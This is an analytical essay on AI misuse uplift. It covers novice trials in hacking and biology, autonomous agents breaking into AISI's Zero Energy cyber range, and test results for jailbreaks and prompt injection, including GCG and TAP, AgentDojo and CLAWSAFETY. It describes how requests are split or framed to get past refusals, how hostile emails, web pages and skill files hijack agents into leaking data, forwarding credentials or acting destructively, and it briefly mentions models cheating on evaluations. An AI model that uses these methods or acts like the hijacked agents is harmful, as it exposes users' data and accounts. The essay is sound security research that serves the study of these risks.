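Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied the low-skill attackers known as script kiddies. They devised eight small attack tasks, divided each into expert-checked steps, and tested ten models on writing the code for each step. The models rarely refused individual steps, even though the same models identified the safety concern in a separate evaluation. This makes jailbreaks hard to distinguish from other misuse, because the model may receive exactly the same text from someone who splits up a request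 to hide its purpose, which is jailbreaking, as from a beginner who only knows how to ask for one piece at a time, which is not.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis estimated the effect for each task separately and then combined the results. The combined estimate was a 59% chance that a random person with the code would outdo a random person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so this result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for that analysis.

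They also found that weaker participants gained the most. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. Still, it fits the RAND result on the easiest chain. In the hacking contest, by contrast, agents seemed to help the strongest teams most. Neither trial supports that pattern, but running an agent well may take skills that using a chatbot or finished code does not.

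### Trials in biology

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than either hacking trial did, but on written and computer-based work. They used eight tests relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds took the six tests that needed no coding, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds took the coding tests, each working either with AI or without it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from ten people answering many questions, which is weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from a larger group would be.

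On a test of practical virology problems, AI raised the novices' average score from 5.1% to 27.7%. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But AI was not the novices' only advantage, because they had up to an hour and a half on the virology test, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The exception was a long virology design exercise, in which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. All of them were given the main scientific paper on the method, so they had to interpret it rather than find it. This suggests that AI helped on the other tests partly by finding the right information. But the exercise also had problems, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and models refused some requests.

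The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every trial to include the model working alone as a third condition. They propose dividing the score of people with AI by the higher of the scores for people alone and AI alone. A result above 1 means the combination beats both. The result for the molecular biology test is about 0.5, so the average novice's score is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by trusting the model's answers more.

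Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That figure covers everyone whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, so it would include anyone who got past a refusal and didn't mention it. It therefore may not conflict with the RAND trial, where half of the AI users met refusals.

Answering questions about a virus is very different from handling one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, which took about three days. Three of the five with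 AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The paper reports a total of three for the control group, but also reports that only one more person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two. Experts helped people who got stuck in either group, which makes the totals even harder to interpret. The pilot's observations are more useful. When volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio during the planning stage, it often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should record how people use AI and where they fail, and put less emphasis on statistical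 significance.

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using safer materials in place of dangerous ones. Participants got a goal but no method, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

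The main test, chosen in advance, was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, those with AI were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (79.7% compared with 62.5%). That finding deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

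The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

So few people finished that the trial had low statistical power, meaning it could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual baseline, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with the usual test, a trial would need about 430 people in each group.

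The trial can still rule out a very large effect. For the core tasks, the confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that would worry them and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. They also say that "no significant difference" should not count as evidence of safety unless a further test shows that any effect is below a limit set in advance. Their example of a worrying uplift is a fivefold increase, which the Active Site results rule out, but those results do not rule out a doubling. For attacks that could kill thousands of people, a doubling would surely matter, so a fivefold limit seems too high.

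The results for partial progress are somewhat different. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. The RAND and *Script Kiddie Uplift* results are similar. In 2025, AI helped novices get started and take a few more steps, but did not often help them finish difficult tasks. Extra steps do no harm if the last one remains impossible, but an attacker can keep working past the point where a trial would end. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

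### What weakens the trials

Trials with safeguards on estimate what users can get from the product as sold, while trials with safeguards off estimate what they could get with a jailbreak that worked every time. None of these trials compared the two conditions using similar people and the same tasks, so none isolates how much jailbreaks contribute.

A trial that measured how much a jailbreak adds would not be hard to design. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that 10% of novices complete a task with the internet, 14% with a guarded model and 22% with the same model unguarded. The unguarded model adds 12 points, of which the safeguards prevent 8, so a perfect jailbreak would add 8 points for someone who has only the guarded model. If another group reached 19% with an open-weight model, the jailbreak would add only 3 points for anyone able to run that model. The argument over open-weight models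 is largely about the size of this last gap.

Participants' skill with AI also limits what a trial can detect. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift today and much more after six months of using AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before randomly assigning them to groups, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it isn't clear that practice alone would have helped. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will do with it after a year or two, which a trial with beginners can't measure.

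Stand-in tasks also differ from a real attack. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified the DNA work. These changes removed obstacles a real attacker would face, including some that AI might have helped with. A trial also has to concentrate on one or two routes to an attack, and finding no uplift there is weak evidence about the others. Volunteers paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone determined to hurt people.

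Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on other tasks that need similar skills. They give the example of requiring the prediction to explain more than 25% of the variation in new results. A task could therefore pass with almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can ethically test whether it predicts performance on a real weapon. The method could still rule out poor proxies, which would be better than choosing tasks by intuition.

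Researchers also struggle to keep the control group from using AI. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it occasionally, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. Such use makes uplift look smaller than it is. The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the trial so that participants can admit to using AI. They also had trouble keeping the treatment constant. One found that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, apparently because the provider had updated the model.

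By the time a trial is published, its models are usually out of date. The RAND trial finished in January 2026 and was published in May. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer agents could solve each of the trial's challenges in under an hour. The finding that 2025 chatbots gave little significant uplift may be sound, but it is a poor basis for decisions about models released since.

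To deal with this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit an equation that predicts *U* from a model's scores on standard tests. Researchers would use it to forecast the uplift from each new model, and would run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast was worrying. This would save a lot of time, but it needs many comparable trials, and there are only a few. The forecasts could also be wrong. In biology, models had beaten experts on written tests before the Active Site trial began, but they made no significant difference to whether novices could complete the core laboratory work.

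### Measuring prompt injection instead

Prompt injection has no equivalent trial because the attacker uses the agent's access rather than gaining skill from it. Researchers could test whether novices write better injections with AI help, but that would be another misuse trial, with injection as the task.

A more useful trial would randomly assign the potential victims to handle email themselves or use an agent. Researchers could recruit office workers, tell them the study involves email security, and give each a practice mailbox full of invented private data. Every mailbox would receive the same ordinary and hostile messages, with some of the hostile messages written to fool a person and others to hijack an agent. The researchers would then count how many mailboxes in each group leaked data.

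If 5% of the mailboxes leaked without an agent and 9% with one, the agent would have added 4 percentage points of risk. This subtracts a baseline, as an uplift trial does, because some people would have fallen for an ordinary scam anyway. The difference could be negative if agents ignored fake login pages that would have fooled their users. Other groups could use an agent that asks for approval before sending anything, or one with fewer permissions. That would show whether people read approval requests and how much each restriction reduces the risk. The researchers could also record how long people take to notice a leak and how much data the attacker gets.

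Such a trial would be expensive, since distinguishing 5% from 9% with 80% power would take about 630 people in each group. Its results would also become outdated quickly as providers fixed weaknesses and attackers changed their messages. Automated attack tests are cheaper and can repeat an attack thousands of times, but they can't show whether a real user would have noticed the attack or clicked "approve".

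Even good trials of both kinds would not show which risk is larger. An uplift trial measures the extra successes per hundred people who attempt an attack, while the mailbox trial would measure the extra losses per hundred people who receive one. Comparing the risks would also require knowing how many people attempt each attack, how many users each attempt reaches and how much damage a success does.

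## Autonomous agents and the comparison with low-skill attackers

Comparing people who use jailbreaks to low-skill attackers made reasonable sense for chatbots that gave advice, but it fits badly with agents that carry out the attack themselves. On this view, a jailbroken assistant makes an ordinary person into a low-skill attacker and nothing worse, and the 2025 trials lend it some support. Low-skill attackers have been around for decades and a competently run company already expects them, so if the view is right, jailbreaks add to a nuisance that defenders know how to handle.

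### Where the comparison comes from

Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) recalls that in 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but breaking into systems did require skill then. Script kiddies ran tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. Schneier uses them to distinguish skill, what a person knows how to do, from ability, what a person can get done. For most of history the two went together, but computers separated them, and each improvement in ready-made tools increased the number of people with some ability and no skill.

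A script kiddie can do only what his tool can do, and he can't repair it if it fails. The tool usually attacks a known flaw, so an organisation that installs updates promptly is safe from most of these attacks. The threat he poses therefore depends mostly on the tools available to him, and calling him "only a script kiddie" stops being reassuring if those tools get much better, even if he has learned nothing.

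### Novices in safety frameworks

AI developers use a similar comparison in their safety frameworks, which set out which model abilities call for stricter safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a comparable threshold for helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Both thresholds depend on how much a model adds to a person's abilities. That suits biology fairly well, because a person still has to do the laboratory work, and novices in the Active Site trial mostly couldn't, with or without AI.

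OpenAI's top risk threshold for hacking, Critical, does not depend on the user's skill. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal", which anyone can state. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models, meets this threshold, according to the safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model one level lower, at High, for biology and chemistry.

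Testers also use human skill levels to grade models. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs these tests, found that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of expert-level tasks.

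Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top category, "Elite". Its better score on hard challenges than on medium ones might be chance, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol's results also rose slightly with difficulty, from 14% to 15% to 17%. No human apprentice or expert has a record like that, which makes it hard to say which kind of human attacker the model resembles.

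### RAND's re-test

In the RAND trial, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as suggest them. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the computing cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

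Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what both novices and fairly technical people failed to do with chatbots. They are probably right, but they did not test this directly, since researchers rather than novices ran the agent. A novice would have to notice, for example, that a process had hung and know what to do about it. These obstacles are small, and the researchers point out that a chatbot can help with the installation.

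The re-test also used newer models and replaced the chatbot, whose advice a person had to understand, type in and correct, with an agent. These results can't show how much each change contributed. If the agent format accounted for most of the difference, the 2025 trials were already underestimating what their models could do for a beginner.

The results also don't show whether an attacker would need a jailbreak. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Security students often do these, so there is less reason for a model to refuse them than to refuse an attack on a real company.

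One model in the re-test saved time and money by using progress another model had made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues think agents could benefit in the same way from an earlier break-in that a real victim has only partly cleaned up. That would especially help an unskilled attacker, because someone else would have done the difficult part.

### The UK institute's hardest network

A capture-the-flag challenge is much smaller than a company's network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step. In April 2026 its main range was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

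AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had beaten it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks are administered separately, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, but nobody planted a way in. Each agent started on an attacking machine with no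 login details and no guidance beyond its objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password. This would give the agent control of the Windows systems on that network.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

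An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI intended the agents to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them fake connections from inside the network and reach the protected internal services straight away. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show what the models can do after getting a foothold, but are little evidence of whether they can get one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

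The simulation also had no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders or responding to them, though protective software ran automatically. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. This could matter when the goal is a stored credential. The software updates dated from before September 2026.

Other differences from a real company could have made the test harder. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that real networks accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that Zero Energy's network may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent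 could improve the results. Haigh wrote that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so a real user would need a jailbreak to match these results. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

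Help Net Security also notes that AISI did not use Zero Energy to measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. But uplift is easy to estimate when the agent needs only a goal. A novice working alone would almost certainly fail on this network, but with an unguarded GPT-6.2 Astra, the same foothold and nobody watching, he would succeed about as often as the agent does.

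### When the agent does the work

The older view of AI hacking emphasized the user's skill for good reason. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that agents couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without people. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Only a person who understood the attack could get them working again. On Zero Energy, the agents worked for many hours without anyone stepping in to help.

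Skill still helps in some cases. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that less expert users tended toward "answer shopping", repeating prompts in the hope of a better reply. But some participants with little or no experience used the AI to learn the concepts they were missing, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. Schneier also thinks all these models work better when skilled people use them.

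Choosing what to attack may also need a person. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which used older models, found that agents performed worse when they had to search a whole web domain for weaknesses instead of attacking a named target. An unskilled user might waste a lot of an agent's time on hopeless targets, but could afford to do so if the agent were cheap enough.

Even an agent can depend on skill that its user doesn't have. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that agents running on software that specialists had built around the model for this kind of work outperformed most of the professional testers they competed with on a real organisation's network. An amateur using such software would be much like a traditional script kiddie, running a tool that an expert had made. The RAND re-test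 mostly avoids that dependence because it used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product made for programmers.

### Scripts do not adapt

A traditional attack script runs the steps its author wrote and stops if they fail. If the target has fixed the flaw or changed its configuration, the script kiddie needs a different script. The Zero Energy agents behaved much more like researchers. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behavior on any of its earlier ranges.

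This weakens the most comforting part of the comparison, that defenders know in advance what an unskilled attacker will try. Before agents, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, a script kiddie couldn't exploit even a publicly known flaw until a better programmer had written the code for it. Claude Code can write and run that code on request. Organisations used to have some time to install a fix between the announcement of a flaw and the first easy-to-use tool for exploiting it, but an agent may shorten this to hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

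Zero Energy had no planted flaws, and the agents found their own way in. Well-maintained systems would be fairly safe from an agent that only exploited known flaws. Updates are still worthwhile against an agent that can find its own way in, but an organisation can no longer assume that they will stop an unskilled attacker.

### Cheap attempts

Cheaper attacks can cause more total harm even if each one is no more effective. Suppose an attempt costs *C* and has probability *p* of earning the attacker *G*. The attempt is worth making, on average, if *pG* > *C*. If a hired expert charges $2,000 and one attempt in ten pays off, the attacker needs targets worth at least $20,000 each. At $168 an attempt, that threshold falls to $1,680. The odds are invented, but at any fixed odds, a lower cost makes less valuable targets worth attacking. Many small firms have been safe from skilled attackers mainly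 because they were not worth the time.

Low prices also make unreliable agents more useful. In Irregular's web tests, models solved some challenges in only 30% to 60% of runs, but a run cost around $2. At least one of five runs would succeed about 83% of the time at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. Irregular therefore counts such challenges as solved. It cautions that the $2 excludes the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any supervisor.

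An attacker can also spend more on a single attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two AISI ranges and found that each doubling of computing brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of levelling off. Money can therefore partly replace skill, and the amount needed depends on the model. According to The Decoder, a test run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. The cheapest model is not the most capable at hacking, but it may be good enough for a criminal who wants to try a thousand companies.

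In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims paying more attention to AI.

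### Targets that fight back

The passive targets in these tests probably make agents look more dangerous than they are. Before it built Zero Energy, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. At a real company, an agent that spent hours experimenting on internal services might alert somebody long before it finished.

How much protection defenders provide depends on the organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports on simulated attacks by a team from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, on two organisations. The team got initial access to both. The water facility quickly detected the intruders and shut them out, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The attackers were human, so the exercise didn't test how stealthy an AI agent would be. It does show why a test range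 without defenders can be a fair model of the government organisation but a poor model of the water facility.

Defenders can also use agents to find flaws in their own software or investigate alerts overnight. Sperisen and colleagues criticise tests that measure only attack for leaving this out, and want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attacking agent. Such tests cost a lot more, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are. Until someone runs them on models like GPT-6.2 Astra, the safest reading is Haigh's, that there is no evidence yet of a model evading a capable security team.

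Models can also score too high by cheating, for instance by finding a shortcut that a real target would not have. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The router error on Zero Energy was AISI's own mistake, but it shows how easily an agent can benefit from a flaw in the test.

### Motive and money

To profit from a stolen administrator's password, a thief has to find data that somebody will pay for, or lock the victim's files and negotiate a ransom, and then collect the money without getting caught. Zero Energy ended before any of these steps. An agent can draft the ransom note, but a beginner may still not know how to launder the payment. The need for these older criminal skills therefore limits the number of people who can profit from a break-in, even an easy one, but it does not limit people who want to cause damage, show off or take revenge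 on an employer.

Schneier is more worried about those outsiders than about professional criminals. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to blow up bridges, but few do either. Schneier thinks this is because their long training instils a moral code along with the skill. AI gives people the ability without the training or the moral code that comes with it.

In a comment on the essay, a reader called Winter offered another explanation, that long training weeds out people who can't control their impulses. Which explanation is right matters little for AI, because a tool that lets people skip training removes a protection whether training improves people or filters them. Another commenter objected that anyone determined to kill can already find a way, and that most people don't want to. This objection is stronger because, if it is right, motive was always the main limit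 and extra ability changes little.

A lack of motive probably limits the worst attacks, those meant to kill, more than it limits ordinary theft by hacking. Far more people seem willing to commit fraud than to poison someone. A hacker can attack from another country, never has to meet the victim and can tell himself that an insurer will pay.

Schneier doubts that safeguards can do much about this in the long run, because people will share open-weight models as they once shared scripts. He estimates that having companies monitor their users for malicious prompts would gain a few months at best. His claim that small open models are already as good as frontier models is too strong, given the lag that AISI and Epoch AI have measured. But the NCSC also expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

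### Does stopping one stop them all?

An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay objected to the whole worry about the number of attackers. The reader wrote that ten orders of magnitude more script kiddies wouldn't matter, because a defence that keeps one of them out will keep them all out, and likewise if one can get in, they all can.

For traditional script kiddies this is nearly correct. A thousand people running the same script against the same server are in effect making a single attempt. If the script has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of them gets in is still 1%.

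If the attempts are instead independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of a break-in and three hundred give 95%. Agents fall between these two cases, because the same model with the same prompt can take a different route each time. On Irregular's web challenges, runs of the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a defence that stopped one run did not necessarily stop the next.

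The Zero Energy results look more like what the reader pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models succeeded every time they finished, so AISI could have learned nearly everything about each model from one run. A defender in that position faces a sharp boundary between models that can get in and models that can't. But the boundary moves with each new release, and a defence that kept out every user of GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed against a successor without safeguards.

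The objection is also limited to attacks on a single target. An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can try many organisations, some of which will have weak defences like those of the government body in the CISA exercise. With more attackers, somebody will find these organisations sooner. The objection may hold for quite a while for a well-defended company, but it offers little reassurance to organisations with weaker defences.

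### Unskilled attackers and prompt injection

The comparison with script kiddies is even less useful for prompt injection. Writing an email that asks an assistant to forward bank statements takes no programming, and the attacker doesn't need to know how to break into anything, because the victim's agent already has access to the statements.

Attacking a well-defended agent can take far more skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of its ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing. The testers found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless, but by combining them with a prompt injection, they got past the product's protections about half the time. A successful attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where she was logged in. The attack took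 a team with expertise in both conventional security and AI agents.

But once experts have worked out such an attack, a beginner may be able to copy it, much as script kiddies copied tools. The "stop one, stop all" objection is stronger here, since a provider that fixes the flaw protects all its users at once, but it is weaker when an attacker uses a language model to reword his message until one version works.

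Skill therefore predicts different things for the two attacks. A more skilled attacker succeeds at prompt injection more often, but what he can steal depends mainly on the agent's permissions. A clumsy email might yield a company's entire customer list if the agent that reads it can access the sales database. A ranking by skill would put the email's sender far below someone who can break into a hardened network, even when the sender steals the more valuable data.

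## Attack tests: how often jailbreaks and injections succeed

Published success rates for jailbreaks and injections can't be compared directly. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-5, automated injections worked in fewer than 5% of trials. In another, splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts got the right answer from the same model about half the time. The two tests gave the attacker different goals and budgets and counted success differently, so the results don't show that GPT-5 is ten times as vulnerable to misuse as to injection. In a harsher injection test, attacks on the closely related GPT-5.1 succeeded in 75% of cases.

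### How testers count a success

To test jailbreaks, researchers collect requests that a model should refuse, and a person or another model rewrites them to get past the refusal. A grader, often a third model, then judges whether the reply would help someone do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two versions of this test. One uses a fixed list of prompts. In the other, the attacker reads each reply and changes tactics, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI ran both without the filters it uses in its products, so real users would find jailbreaks harder than these tests suggest.

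An injection test needs simulated user accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses AgentDojo, which has mock email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as finding out who is coming to an event, and encounters hostile text in something it reads while doing the task. Software then checks whether the agent sent the attacker's email or transferred the money. This check requires less judgement than grading an answer, but the result depends on the permissions the testers gave the agent.

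Jailbreaking a leading model gains an attacker nothing if a weak open-weight model would give the same answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tried a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions of a popular test. Most models scored over 80%, and even relatively weak ones did well.

The two attackers also use their attempts differently. A jailbreaker sees every reply and can try again at once, though the provider can watch him. An injector often can't see why an attack on a stranger's agent failed, and each failure may leave a suspicious email in the stranger's inbox. But he can open his own account with the same product, practise on his own mailbox, and then send only the version that worked to a million people. One attempt in a test might therefore represent either one draft that an attacker tries out or one victim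 he targets.

### Automated injections

Hofer and colleagues used two jailbreak methods, GCG and TAP, against agents. GCG needs access to the model's weights. It swaps tokens in the attack text and keeps the changes that make the attacker's preferred reply more likely, which usually produces near-gibberish. TAP only needs to send text to the agent and observe its responses. One model writes candidate injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the best candidates.

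Hofer and colleagues combined each of five user tasks with each of four hostile goals in each of AgentDojo's four domains, for a total of 80 pairs. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the best TAP attacks succeeded in 45.2% of trials and the best GCG attacks in 24.1%. On GPT-5, TAP attacks succeeded in 4.7% of trials. However, the researchers ran the search four times and tried each resulting injection six times, and at least one attempt worked on 30% of the pairs.

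Those attacks on GPT-5 were all-purpose, written without knowing what the user would ask for, as is usual for a stranger sending an email. They failed on every travel task, a domain that was not included in the search that produced them. Attacks developed on one company's model also worked poorly on other companies' models. GCG text that worked on Qwen succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker does best by developing attacks on the target model itself, where the provider has some chance of noticing.

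Injections succeeded much more often when a stronger model wrote them. Against GPT-5, all-purpose injections written by GPT-5 itself succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those written by GPT-5-mini. The attacking models sometimes refused to write injections, or wrote ones that warned the target not to trust them. Hofer and colleagues reduced these problems by presenting the work as a defensive security assessment, which is close to a jailbreak. So refusal training probably gives some protection against injection too, by making it harder for attackers to get help from the best models.

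Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, gave the attacker a much stronger position. They tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people let into their files, email and development tools. In each of 120 cases, the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary office work before it came across hostile material in a web page, an email or a skill file (a set of instructions that the agent treats as procedure). The researchers refined the attacks by trial and error until they looked like normal workplace material. They ran each case three times and counted the majority result.

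| Model | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 20% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 37.5% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45% | 60% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The emails came from senders the agent had reason to trust, and a skill file works only if an attacker can get it onto the user's machine. The web tests are closest to an attack by a stranger and had the lowest success rates. Such differences in test design probably explain most of the gap between 4.7% for GPT-5 and 75% for GPT-5.1, though the models differ too.

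An overall rate also combines harms of very different severity, so a company choosing between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 would learn more from the rates for each type of harm. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or destroyed anything, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases where that was the attacker's goal. GPT-5.1 forwarded credentials and took destructive actions in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

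In both studies, the models resisted blunt commands most easily. GPT-5 ignored most text disguised as an urgent order from an administrator, and the injections that succeeded fit the user's task. When web text was phrased as an instruction, Sonnet 4.6 checked it against other sources, but it accepted similar content phrased as a plain statement of fact.

### Role confusion

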